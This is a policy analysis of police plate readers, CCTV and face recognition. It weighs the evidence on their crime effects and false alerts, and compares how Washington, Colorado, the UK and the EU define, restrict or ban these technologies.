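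Comparing one year with the next gives only weak evidence of what the cameras contribute. According to LAist's *‘Don’t Flock me’*, Berkeley police solved 34% of robberies in 2024 and 49% in 2025, the year they installed 52 Flock cameras, and they partly credited the plate data. Extra detectives or the arrest of one busy gang could produce the same increase. Ruling that out would require a comparison with similar cities that had no new cameras over the same months.

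San Francisco shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?* (Rosalsky, 2026) examines city leaders' claim that AI-powered cameras helped cause a dramatic fall in car crime. Thefts from vehicles fell by 78% there between 2022 and 2025, against 37% across California, according to *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (GrowSF, 2026). GrowSF, a local advocacy group, dates the sharp drop to September 2023, when the city began an operation against organised crews and the people who bought their stolen goods. The city had installed only the first 100 of 400 planned plate readers when it issued *San Francisco's new public safety camera technology delivering early results* in 2024, by which time property crime was already down 33% on the year before. The plate readers may have helped keep car crime low, but they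 cannot have started the fall.

Flock's best-known claim is that its cameras help solve 10% of reported crime in the United States. Flock Safety's *How many crimes do automated license plate readers (ALPRs) solve, anyway?* describes the survey of customers that the company's employees combined with FBI data to derive the figure. Two academics oversaw the work. *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* (Koebler, 2024) reports that one of them, Johnny Nhan, later said he would have done it "much differently" and that police records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistics. Even with perfect records, an officer who ticks a box to say that a camera helped has not shown that the case would have gone unsolved without it.

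### Plate readers and car theft

The largest study is a 2026 working paper by Mourtgos and Adams, two criminologists who are former police officers. They used the dates when 216 police agencies switched on their first Flock camera to compare monthly crime in those agencies' areas with crime in areas whose agencies had no Flock cameras. Flock supplied the dates but did not fund the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent study*.

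The method compares changes in crime rather than crime levels. If car thefts fell by 15% in towns with cameras and by 4% elsewhere over the same months, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 11 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if thefts would have changed by the same percentage in both groups of towns without the cameras.

Mourtgos and Adams estimated that thefts fell by about 11% in the year after installation, relative to the comparison agencies, as they explain in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. The rate at which police cleared car thefts by making an arrest rose by about 16%. That gain is small in absolute terms, since a 16% increase would raise the national clearance rate for reported car thefts from its 2023 level of 8.2% to about 9.5%. The cameras did not detectably speed up the return of stolen cars overall, though the typical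 recovered car came back about six hours sooner.

The working paper's weak point is timing. West (2026) notes in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* that thefts in the towns with cameras were already falling relative to the other towns in the four months before installation, and that arrest rates started rising three months before. Police departments often buy cameras during a wider campaign against car theft, so the campaign may explain some of the improvement. Wrong installation dates or unrecorded trial cameras could also explain the early rise in arrests, in which case more of the improvement would be due to the cameras. West works for the Institute for Justice, which is suing Norfolk over its cameras, but he takes these figures from the working paper's monthly estimates.

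The researchers also measured car theft as a ratio of other property crime. Before installation, that ratio moved similarly in both groups. Afterwards, it fell by 5.2% in the camera towns. This estimate is about half the headline figure and is more believable. In a city with 1,000 car thefts a year and no change in other property crime, a 5.2% drop would mean about 50 fewer car thefts a year.

Older experiments had stronger designs but tested plate readers mounted on patrol cars, which cover much less ground than fixed networks. *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots* (Lum, Hibdon and colleagues, 2011) randomly assigned patrols with readers to 15 of 30 places with frequent car crime and found no detectable effect on theft. In *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), also a randomised experiment, officers with readers recovered more stolen cars and made more arrests,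 but theft did not fall.

Fixed license plate readers may do better where drivers cannot avoid them. Atlantic City lies on a barrier island, and its police put readers on every road in and out. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader Technology*, found fewer shootings, car thefts and property crimes afterwards, but no fall in violent crime overall. They mainly compared the city with its own past, so another change at about the same time could have caused the result. Most cities have more entrances, so the finding may not apply to them.

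All these studies estimate the effect of adding readers to a police department's existing methods. None separates the effect of instant alerts from that of searching stored records, so a legislator cannot use the 11% or the 5.2% to predict how much a deletion deadline or a warrant rule would reduce the benefit to police.

### Ordinary cameras and face recognition

The evidence on ordinary video cameras is older and much larger. In a 2019 review, *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, Eric Piza and colleagues pooled 76 evaluations from four decades and found about 13% less crime in places with cameras than in comparison places. They found the largest effect in car parks and no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras that staff watched live had a larger effect than cameras that only recorded.

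Recordings can still help solve crimes that the cameras failed to deter. In *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (2017), Matthew Ashby examined about 251,000 crimes on Britain's railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had useful footage in 29% of them and were more likely to identify the offender in those cases. But railway stations have far more cameras than most streets, and cases with useful footage may have been easier to solve even without it. Someone also had to fetch and watch the recordings, so the results do not show what police gain from AI search.

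Much less is known about face recognition. In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 and linked adoption of the software to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. But adoption dates don't show how often officers ran a search or which cases the software solved, and cities that bought it early may have been improving their detective work in other ways. The Essex figures for live face recognition come to about one arrest for every 19,000 faces scanned, but they don't show how many of the suspects officers would otherwise have found at their home addresses. False matches and the arrests that follow from them are a separate harm, which bears on whether to ban the technology.

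### Instant alerts and stored records

Hot-list alerts do not depend on stored readings, so a legislature can keep the alerts and limit searches of those readings. It needs to know how much of the benefit comes from the alerts and how much from the searches.

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of plates read. In Austin, Texas, auditors reviewed the police department's plate readers from March to December 2024. The cameras made about 75 million readings and produced more than 13,000 matches, which led to 165 arrests and about 134 prosecutions, according to Austin Monitor's *Audit flags oversight gaps in APD license plate reader pilot* (2025). The calculation is:

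13,000 ÷ 75,000,000 ≈ 0.00017, or 0.017%

About one reading in 5,800 was a hit, and police made one arrest for roughly every 450,000 readings. Over 99.98% of the readings were of vehicles that were not on any list when they passed.

The hit rate shows how much information about other people police collect for each alert, and so how much a rule that deletes non-hits would protect. A system with a low hit rate can still be useful, since one hit in a million could be a kidnapper's car. Austin's policy was to delete readings after seven days. According to the Austin Chronicle, a police official told the council that most of the arrests were for stolen vehicles or outstanding warrants. Police could have made arrests of that kind from alerts alone, without any stored history.

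Hit rates are hard to compare between cities. Sioux Falls, South Dakota, reported 2,100 hits from just over 400,000 vehicles in a month, according to KORN Radio's *License plate imaging helps solve theft cases*. That is about 0.5%, or thirty times Austin's rate. Part of the gap may come from how broad each city's hot list is, and part from whether a car that passes ten cameras counts once or ten times. In Los Angeles, about 50,000 alerts over two months came from 5,911 different plates. A statute that requires agencies to publish hit rates should specify whether to count readings or vehicles.

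San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) is unusually helpful because it counts alerts and investigations separately. In 2024 alerts led officers to 223 stolen vehicles, 18 vehicles on the department's own hot list and one missing person, and plate data helped in another 50 investigations. Alerts made up more than four-fifths of these cases, but nearly all of them concerned stolen vehicles, while the investigations included seven homicides, six robberies, three kidnappings and five sexual offences. A legislature that gave every case the same weight would badly undervalue the stored records used in investigations.

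Officers ran more than 140,000 queries that year, or about 2,800 for each investigation the department counts as a success. The ratio is rough, because one homicide can take hundreds of queries and the department may have failed to log some successes. But it suggests that most searches produce nothing useful, which is a reason to measure a search rule's effect by how many fewer cases police solve rather than how many fewer searches they run.

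If San Diego's count is complete, the city would have lost at most 50 of its 292 cases under a law requiring police to delete non-hits at once. It would have lost fewer under a warrant rule, because detectives investigating a homicide can often show probable cause. Each restriction can be measured by the number of cases the city would have lost.

| Restriction | Cases that count as a loss |
|---|---|
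| Deleting non-hits at once | Police solved the case by searching stored readings and had no other route to the suspect |
| A shorter retention period | The decisive reading was older than the limit, and nobody could have asked in time to preserve it |
| A warrant for stored searches | Officers lacked probable cause when they searched, or the lead went cold while they waited for a judge |
| Searches only for serious crimes | A search solved an offence that the law leaves off its list |
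| Limits on sharing | The decisive reading belonged to another agency, and police could not have got it by a specific request |
| A ban on face recognition | Police had no other way to put a name to the suspect |
| Checks before a traffic stop | A wanted car got away while the officer was checking |

Agencies could collect most of these figures by adding a few fields to their case files: whether the lead came from an alert or a search, what evidence officers already had, and whose camera made the reading. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum 2019) examines whether detectives closed more robbery and car-theft cases, and how quickly, after a city installed nearly 100 fixed readers. Researchers could use the same method to compare investigations before and after a state introduces a warrant rule. A city that cannot afford cameras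 at every site could choose the first sites at random, so that researchers could fairly compare sites with and without them.

Washington State's new plate-reader law, *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), requires agencies to report some of the data needed to measure what police gain from plate readers. By December 2027 each agency must file an annual report with its total readings, alerts and successful searches, the stops, arrests and prosecutions that followed, and the stolen vehicles it recovered. But agencies need not separate arrests that began with an alert from those that followed a search, and they need not count mistaken stops. Austin's city council told the city's auditors to count the matches on manually entered plates that proved wrong on further investigation.

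### Misread plates and outdated lists

A plate reader that is usually right can still produce many false alerts, because wanted cars are rare. Suppose a million cars pass, 100 of them are wanted, and the software misreads 5% of plates. It correctly flags about 95 wanted cars. It also misreads about 50,000 ordinary plates, and if one in a thousand of those misreadings matches a number on the hot list, there are about 50 false alerts. More than a third of all alerts are then wrong.

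Real results can be worse than in this invented example. Police in Roseville, California, received 1,427 alerts over two years for cars supposedly stolen or used in a felony, and the camera had misread the plate in 71% of them, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). Most such errors do no harm, because an officer looks at the photograph and ignores the alert.

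When officers fail to notice an error, the stop can be frightening. In 2023, a camera in Española, New Mexico, read the last digit of a plate as 7 instead of 2, and police handcuffed a 12-year-old whose older sister was driving, according to a lawsuit that CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* describes. In 2020, officers in Aurora, Colorado, forced a mother and her family, including a six-year-old, to lie on hot pavement because their plate had supposedly matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. The city paid $1.9 million to settle the case.

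The Institute for Justice found at least 27 wrongful stops or arrests since 2018 that involved fixed plate readers, and later expanded its list to 36. In nearly two-thirds of the 27, officers pointed guns before realising the mistake. Machine errors explained only about a third. In the others, people had entered a wrong number, failed to remove a recovered car from the police list or misunderstood the system's output. The institute collected the cases from news reports and court records, so it probably missed many, and its list cannot show how often an alert leads to a wrongful stop.

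Los Angeles provides a better basis for an estimate. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, covers alerts from cameras inside police cars in August and September 2025. Officers recovered 337 stolen vehicles and made 74 arrests after those alerts. In another 161 alerts, about one for every two cars recovered, the camera read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen. A better camera would not have prevented any of these. The inspector general warned that the department's records of what officers did were incomplete. In 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrest, officers used "high-risk" tactics, which involve drawn guns. An innocent driver whose car is still listed as stolen risks the same treatment.

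American police may stop a driver if they have reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts suggesting a crime and is a lower standard than probable cause. Under section 3(6) of the Washington law, a license plate match alone is not reasonable suspicion. Before stopping the car, an officer must either develop independent grounds for the stop or make two checks. The officer must immediately look at the car to confirm that its plate matches the image on the screen, and must confirm by other means that the plate number is in one of the databases the law allows.

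The wording does not fully guard against misread plates. If a camera photographs a plate ending in 2 and the software reads the 2 as a 7, the car's plate still matches the image. The officer will catch the mistake only by searching the database for the number on the car, because the number in the alert will bring up the same wrong entry. Austin's earlier rule, which Flock Safety's *Austin TX PD* reproduces, is clearer because it requires the officer to compare the plate with the information that the reader captured and reported.

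Neither rule helps when police have recovered a car but left it on the list, because checking the list again only confirms the outdated entry. Washington also requires agencies to apply available updates at least once every 24 hours, which helps only after someone has corrected the original record. Section 3(6) covers only hot-list matches, so it would not have helped three people in a red Alfa Romeo in San Diego in November 2025. Police had no plate number for a car involved in an attempted carjacking, so they searched by description. They found the wrong Alfa Romeo, five miles from the crime, and one passenger spent nearly a month in jail.

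Checking a plate hinders police only slightly. It takes little time, although an officer in heavy traffic may lose a car while doing it. Austin's police made their 165 arrests under a similar rule, and an assistant chief reported no unjustified stops, according to Community Impact's *75M license plates scanned under rebooted Austin police program* (2025). The department was judging its own officers, but there is little sign that the checks made the alerts useless.

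### The police and prosecutors' case

Police argue that many crimes go unsolved because investigators lack a first lead. A witness to a shooting is more likely to remember a grey pickup truck than its number plate. Raymond Tierney, Suffolk County's district attorney, told New York lawmakers in November 2026 that his investigators search plate-reader data for vehicles matching such descriptions (Campbell, 2026, *NY civil liberties groups push for 48-hour limit*). A lead may be worth having even if only one search in a thousand produces one, and departments short of officers have few cheap alternatives.

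Stored records can also clear people. In May 2026, someone shot and killed a woman on a street in Tustin, California, soon after she testified against her ex-husband in a restraining-order case, which made him the obvious suspect. The city's police chief, Sean Thuilliez, who heads the state's police chiefs' association, says plate readers helped detectives quickly rule him out and arrest a former boyfriend at the Mexican border, all within a weekend.

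Crimes that come to light late are the hardest problem for reformers. Albany County's sheriff, Craig Apple, told the New York hearing that tips often arrive after days, weeks or months. He called a 48-hour limit on keeping data "unrealistic" and said the state might as well remove the cameras. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a 60-day limit in 2025, saying it could hinder searches for missing people and work on cold cases. Police can't know when they collect an ordinary reading whether it will matter a year later, and a judge can't order them to produce one they have deleted.

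The Tustin detectives used records that were at most a few days old, in a murder case with an identified suspect, so the case is a much stronger argument against immediate deletion than against a warrant rule or a limit of several weeks. Tierney's example also needs stored data, but the same kind of search put the San Diego passenger in jail, and the example supports letting police look for leads more than it supports arresting people on the result. Apple is right that a very short limit would destroy some useful evidence. How much depends on how old the records are when police search them, which can be measured from search logs.

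## Deciding which technologies and acts the law covers

A statute's deletion deadlines and warrant rules apply only to the systems and searches it defines. Legislators can define these by device, data type or function. A device definition names a kind of equipment, such as plate readers. A data definition names a kind of information, usually biometric identifiers, which are measurements of a person's body or behaviour that can single that person out. A function definition describes a use of recordings, whatever the equipment, such as searching them to find out who a person is or where they have been. A law that relies on a device or data definition may restrict searches by plate or face but still let officers search the same footage for a red jacket.

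### Washington's plate-reader law

Washington State's Driver Privacy Act, Senate Bill 6002, defines its scope by device, covering automatic license plate readers. It is the state's first set of legal restrictions on them, according to *What to Know About the New Restrictions on Flock*, a guide from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises Washington's local governments. In 2025, more than 80 cities, six counties and three tribal governments in the state had contracts with Flock or other plate-reader companies, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Bill introduced to regulate Flock automatic license plate reader cameras* (2026). Senator Yasmin Trudeau introduced the bill in January 2026. The Senate passed it 39 to 10 and the House 84 to 10, and it took effect when Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 30.

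The plate-reader act that the Washington State Legislature passed forbids state and local agencies to use plate readers or their data except for listed purposes. It also sets rules on deletion, sharing, privately held data and penalties. Section 2(4) defines a plate reader as a system, software or algorithm "used to convert images of license plates into computer-readable data". Because software alone meets this definition, an ordinary street camera becomes part of a plate reader once an agency runs plate-reading software on its footage. Speed, school-bus and toll cameras are exempt, but speed and school-bus cameras lose the exemption if an agency connects them to a plate reader for other purposes. ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) defines a plate reader in nearly the same words.

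A definition based on the device is easy to apply. A police chief knows whether the department has plate readers, and a legislature can tailor purposes and deadlines to them. Vendors also tend to describe the product narrowly. Axon (2026) told Kentucky legislators that the technology reads "license plates, not faces" and does not identify drivers or passengers.

That may be true of Axon's cameras, but companies sell different products under the same name. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* advertises one typed search across video and plate-reader images, with real-time alerts and connections to other companies' video. A device definition goes out of date when a vendor adds a function the legislature did not anticipate. Flock added typed search only months before Washington's bill appeared.

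### Does Washington's law cover search by description?

The act's limits depend on which camera took the picture, and they are strictest for images from plate readers. Section 2(3) counts everything that a plate-reader system collects as plate-reader data, including photographs and "other identifying information". Police may compare these data with certain official databases, or with plate numbers and vehicle characteristics that an officer considers relevant to investigating a stolen car, a missing person or a sufficiently serious crime. The list does not mention a person's clothes or build. On a plain reading, an officer in Washington may search plate-reader images for a grey pickup truck involved in a robbery, but not for a man in a black and white hat. 404 Media reports that searches for people by their appearance have sometimes covered many hundreds of Flock cameras at once.

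Section 2(3) leaves recordings from body and dashboard cameras out of plate-reader data, which makes sense because a short deletion deadline could destroy evidence of how officers behaved. The exemption ends if someone converts the recordings into plate characters. It also ends if someone indexes them, analyses them or makes them searchable by "license plate number, individual, vehicle, biometric identifier, or other unique identifier" to identify people or vehicles or work out where they were.

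A search of body-camera video for "red jacket, black backpack" probably does not end the exemption. The words "or other unique identifier" imply that the earlier items in the list are unique identifiers too, and a red jacket is not unique. Wilful misuse is also a crime under the act, and judges usually read unclear criminal provisions in the defendant's favour. One can still argue that the search ends the exemption, because "individual" is a separate item in the list and the officer is looking for an individual. The courts had not yet applied the act when MRSC wrote its guide.

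The clause is also flawed because it removes an exemption without stating that the recording then becomes plate-reader data. Section 2(3) defines plate-reader data as data collected by a plate-reader system, so a body camera not connected to plate-reading software collects none. A judge might still treat video indexed by face as covered, because otherwise the reference to biometric identifiers would have almost no effect.

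Washington's act does not cover fixed street cameras unless an agency reads plates from their footage. If Seattle bought BriefCam, the program that Police Scotland is trying out, officers could search street video for a red jacket and the act would not apply. Where one platform handles both plates and ordinary video, a court could treat all the footage as data from a plate-reader system, but a vendor could try to avoid that by selling the functions separately. According to The Next Web, Flock already describes OS Investigate, its tool for searching by patterns of movement, as separate from its plate-reader product. Even if the products are treated as separate, the act would still cover the plate readings that OS Investigate uses, but it might not cover the video.

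Washington could close most of this gap with a short amendment. The amendment would have to apply the clause on searchable recordings to every camera that films a public place, state that such recordings count as regulated data, and cover searches by description as well as by unique identifier.

### Defining the data

Defining the law's scope by type of data works well for faces. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, which the Home Office quotes in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), defines biometric data as the product of "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. A photograph of a crowd does not meet this definition until software turns the faces into templates. The definition also covers voices and ways of walking, so Parliament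 need not amend it whenever a company learns to measure another characteristic. Illinois's biometric privacy law will become outdated sooner because it has a closed list of identifiers, which includes face geometry but not gait.

Neither version covers number plates or jackets, because they are not part of anyone's body. Software that tracks people between cameras by a combination of clothes, build and gait is a borderline case. It may single out one person in a station for an afternoon, then lose track of him when he changes his coat. A vendor could argue that this is not unique identification, and a regulator could reply that it is, because it lasts long enough for the police to follow him home.

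### Colorado's attempt to define the function

As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-070* (2026) defined the databases it covered by their function. It would have required officials to get a warrant, with some exceptions, before using any database that reveals where a person or vehicle was more than 24 hours earlier. It covered photographs, video, license plate readings, face recognition data and phone location data, whether a public body or a company held them.

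The bill exempted recordings from body cameras, dashboard cameras and cameras in government buildings on two conditions. First, officials could not index or search the recordings by a unique identifier to track anyone, which is close to Washington's rule. Second, access to the recordings could not reveal a person's past location "through a database query or similar search process". The second condition did not require a unique identifier, so a typed search for a red jacket would have ended the exemption.

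Colorado's law also lets officials file recordings by case number or by the officer wearing the camera. Washington's act has no such provision, so its clause, read literally, could apply to an internal investigator who searches body-camera files by an officer's name to check where that officer was during a shift.

The Colorado Municipal League (CML), which represents towns and cities, objected in its *Position Paper* (2026) that the word "database" could bring doorbell video, business footage and routine case files under the warrant rule. The objection is sound, because the bill defined a database as any physical or digital storage system containing photographs or video, and defined access to include viewing it. A detective would apparently have needed a warrant to open a case file and watch last week's video from a burgled shop. The shopkeeper's permission would not have been enough, because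 the bill required consent from the people whose locations the video revealed.

The sponsors answered this by narrowing the whole bill. On February 23 the Senate Judiciary Committee adopted an amendment "defining the databases included in the bill", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-070* (2026), and sent the bill on by five votes to two. The version printed afterwards covered only material captured with plate-reader technology, dropping phone data and face recognition data. The sponsors could instead have given shop and doorbell video the same conditional exemption as body cameras, which would have let detectives watch it freely but required a warrant to search it for a person.

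Even the narrower wording covered uses that nobody had complained about. In a later entry in its *Position Papers*, the league objected that data from traffic enforcement cameras would have to be deleted after 30 days, when drivers might still be disputing their fines. The committee's version did let a supervisor keep records needed for a legal proceeding, but only after making a written determination based on specific facts. Washington avoided the problem by exempting traffic cameras in its definitions.

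The bill died in the Senate on April 29, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-070 Fiscal Note* (2026). Its broad wording had been removed two months earlier, so it cannot have been the only obstacle. Police chiefs, sheriffs and prosecutors had testified against the bill, and the league opposed its warrant rule and paperwork requirements as well as its definitions.

A definition based on function can safely be broader when the duty attached to it is lighter. If Colorado had only required officials to log each use of a database, a definition that included case files would have been a nuisance. Under a warrant rule, the same definition could have stopped ordinary detective work. A legislature could require logging for a wide range of searches and warrants only for a narrower group, such as searches that combine sightings from several cameras.

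The law could also limit the definition to automated searches. One possible wording would cover using software to search recordings of public places for a person or vehicle, by identifier or description, to identify them or establish where they have been. This would exclude a detective who watches a shop's video from start to finish and a traffic engineer who counts cars. It would cover a station guard who uses software to search for a lost child in a yellow coat, so the law would need an exception for emergencies.

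The words "in order to" also make the definition hard to apply. A police force may index all its video so that staff can blur faces before releasing it, and later discover that the index can also be used to find people. A definition based on the index's purpose would not cover it when the force builds it, while one based on what the index could do would cover almost any modern video archive. Regulating each search by its purpose avoids both problems, provided that the system records why officers ran the search.

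### What a function definition leaves out

A definition based on function should go out of date more slowly than the others, because people will want to identify and track one another whatever equipment is available. But like a warrant rule, it doesn't limit the storage of video, and better software could later make a city's old, unsearched video searchable.

A definition limited to identifying and tracking also leaves out software that draws conclusions about people without identifying them. The Home Office's consultation calls this inferential technology. One of its examples is a system that alerts police when someone repeatedly paces at a known suicide spot. Such a system may save lives, but the same technique could flag a person as nervous or deceptive, and police could stop them without learning their name or where they had been.

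The Home Office asked separately whether a new law should cover object recognition, which finds people by their clothing, bags or vehicles. Its example was police searching hundreds of hours of high-street video for someone in a jacket of a particular colour and style. This is attribute search, which few governments have asked about so directly. Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government's response, promises a statute on biometrics, face recognition and "similar technologies". Whether that includes attribute search will depend on the statute's definitions.

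The consultation also asked whether the list of technologies should be flexible, so that others could be added without Parliament considering each one. A flexible list would keep a definition based on devices or data up to date. However, the planned law will give police powers as well as duties, so adding a technology could authorise its use as well as restrict it. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting ministers add safeguards by regulation but requiring a vote in Parliament for new powers.

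### Five uses under three definitions

The table shows how each definition applies to five uses of cameras, assuming that the law binds everyone and that the function definition includes searches by description.

| Use | Device: reads number plates | Data: uniquely identifying measurements of the body | Function: searching to identify or track |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hot-list alert on a passing car | Covered | Not covered | Covered, unless the law exempts live checks |
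| A typed search of street video for "red jacket, black backpack" | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A face search of old street footage | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A month of one car's plate-reader sightings | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| A shop's private face watchlist | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

A state with both a plate-reader law and a biometric law would cover four of the five uses, all but the typed search by description. Washington comes close because a separate 2020 statute governs its agencies' use of face recognition, but neither law restricts a shop's watchlist. A legislature with similar laws may therefore do better to add a short provision on typed searches than to replace its laws with one general definition, which would also mean reconsidering rules that police already follow.

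### Vehicles without plates, drones and body cameras

Washington's act lists vehicle characteristics among the protected data, but it applies only to systems that read plates. Software that recognised a car by its colour, dents and roof rack without reading the plate would fall outside the definition. Such software is a realistic possibility. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, discusses a company presentation on finding vehicles from less initial information, including vehicles that seem to be travelling together. He adds that anyone with broad access to phone location data can do the same. This is a reason to regulate the tracking rather than the camera.

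Colorado's committee dealt with the problem by widening the definition of a plate reader to cover any system that turns images of "license plates, vehicle characteristics, or vehicle occupants" into computer-readable data. That would have included software that describes a car or its driver, but not software that describes a pedestrian.

A statute also needs a rule for information that these systems derive from the data they collect. Washington's act protects data that a plate reader "collects", whereas the ACLU's model bill also protects anything "derived, or inferred" from the readings. The difference would matter for a list of cars that often travel together or a prediction of where a driver will go next. Washington police may use plate readings to produce such a list only for the purposes the act permits, but it is less clear that the act's deletion deadline applies to the list itself.

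Washington's law covers plate-reading software on any "mobile or fixed" camera, and a law with this wording needs no separate definition for drones that read plates. The definition does not cover a drone that follows a pedestrian by his clothing. Flock's chief executive has called drones the company's fastest-growing business, according to The Next Web, so this gap will probably matter more each year. Body cameras need different treatment because people have a strong interest in keeping footage of police conduct. A legislature can leave the recordings under its existing body-camera rules and regulate only searches that use them to identify or track people.

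### Whose cameras, and where

The ACLU's model bill and both versions of Colorado's bill regulate government bodies and people acting for them. Washington's act does mostly the same but adds some duties for vendors. The argument for leaving out private users is that the state, unlike a shop, can arrest and imprison people, and that private cameras have so many uses that a single rule would suit few of them. The argument for including them is that a shop can bar someone from the place where they buy food because of a false match, and that police can ask the shop for its results. A law can cover such requests without regulating shops, as Colorado's bill did by covering official access to privately owned databases.

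The Home Office first proposed to cover only law enforcement. In response, Page's *Two cameras, two rules* argued for consistent standards for police and private operators using live face recognition in public spaces. The government now plans a statute covering law enforcement, other public bodies and limited safeguarding uses, with a separate code for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). British businesses must already comply with general data protection law when they process facial data, so leaving them out of the new statute creates a smaller gap than it would in most American states.

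A law limited to public places also has to define them. The filmed person's location is a better test than ownership, because a shopping centre is private property that thousands of strangers use, and a doorbell camera on a private porch may film the pavement. The ACLU's model bill defines a "secured area" as one with clear boundaries and specific entry points where access is limited and the public may not enter. A legislature could treat everywhere outside the home and these secured areas as public, which would include stations and shops but exclude a locked laboratory.

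### Live images and stored records

Colorado's 24-hour rule did not restrict alerts or searches of data less than a day old, so police could have chased a stolen car without waiting for a judge. It was also easy to state. But an officer could have looked up the same car every morning and learned a month of its movements without ever searching data more than a day old. After the committee extended the period to 72 hours, a lookup every third day would have been enough. A law with this kind of threshold therefore needs to count repeated searches for the same person or vehicle together.

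A law that covers only live scanning would miss much police use of face recognition. By December 2025, ten police forces in England and Wales had used live face recognition, while police were running more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database alone. Officers in two forces could also use a phone app to check the face of someone on the street against custody photographs. The Home Office included all three uses in its proposed framework, reasoning that the intrusion varies with the circumstances of each use.

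## Choosing between a ban and a list of permitted uses for face recognition

A legislature that regulates face recognition must choose how much of it to allow. The strictest laws forbid police to use it at all. Milder ones forbid only live use, allow listed purposes if a judge or another authority approves first, or limit searches to serious crimes. The loosest laws let police choose their purposes and regulate only their methods, such as whom they put on a watchlist and when they delete the face data of people who are not on it.

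### Full bans

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and others followed, and in 2020 Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to shops and other businesses that serve the public.

The main argument for a full ban is that some people will avoid crowds if the state can put a name to every face in them, even if the software makes no mistakes and the police behave carefully. Someone deciding whether to join a demonstration cannot read the watchlist or check that a camera is off. The European Commission accepts part of this argument. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, it warns that a "feeling of constant surveillance" can indirectly discourage people from assembling, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In *Glukhin*, the Russian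 government used the technology against a peaceful protester.

Supporters of bans also argue that permitted uses tend to grow. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament restricted Pride marches and extended police face recognition to petty offences, including attending a banned march. The state already had the software and a database of faces, so the extension required only a change in the law.

It is hard to say how many people such powers deter, because nobody can count those who stay at home. Budapest's Pride march that June was the largest in its history despite the threat of identification, but the threat may still have kept away people with more to lose, such as a teacher who had not come out at work.

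Opponents of bans point to the cases that police would fail to solve. A detective with a clear picture of a murderer and no name has few substitutes for a face search, and a full ban forbids that search as well as the scanning of a protest. A law could instead forbid face recognition only at demonstrations, which would address the worst of the deterrent effect on protesters and leave far fewer cases unsolved. But protesters would then have to trust the police to switch the system off, which a full ban would not require.

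Cities have found bans hard to maintain. San Francisco's first ban was broad enough to cover face unlock on city employees' phones, and the city amended it within the year. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five face recognition searches for them, and that police in Austin, which also had a ban, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force.

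Other legislatures gave up their bans. From July 2021 Virginia forbade local police to use face recognition without the legislature's specific approval, and a year later it replaced that rule with a list of permitted uses. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and relaxed the ban in July 2022, during a surge in violent crime. The new ordinance let police request a search to identify a suspect in a violent crime, but did not let them scan the streets. It required trained examiners to check the result and the department to report its searches to the city council.

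A private non-profit, Project NOLA, was meanwhile building its own camera network in the city, with face recognition on more than 200 cameras. The group compared passing faces with its own watchlist and sent alerts to officers' phones. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that these alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests since early 2023, some for non-violent offences, and that the department had left them out of its reports to the council. The police superintendent had suspended the alerts in April 2025.

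New Orleans had regulated its police's use of face recognition, but someone else ran the software and officers received the results on their phones. Austin's police also let someone else run the software. A ban, or any narrower rule, therefore has to forbid officers to request, receive or act on an identification that they could not lawfully make themselves.

### The EU's ban on live use

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, begins with a ban in Article 5(1)(h) on using "real-time" remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

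In the definition, "remote" identification means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database, so a phone that checks its owner's face does not count. "Real-time" includes near-instant processing, so police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short delay. A privately owned place counts as publicly accessible if an undetermined number of people can enter, even if they need a ticket. The ban binds police and anyone acting on their behalf, but a shop that scans for thieves on its own account has to follow other rules.

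The article has three exceptions:

- Police may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons.
- They may act to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable.
- They may locate or identify a suspect in an offence listed in Annex II of the act, if national law punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The annex includes murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not ordinary theft or burglary.

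The four-year test is based on the longest sentence a court could impose for the offence, not on what the suspect probably did. A minor drug dealer may meet the test because the same offence also covers major dealers.

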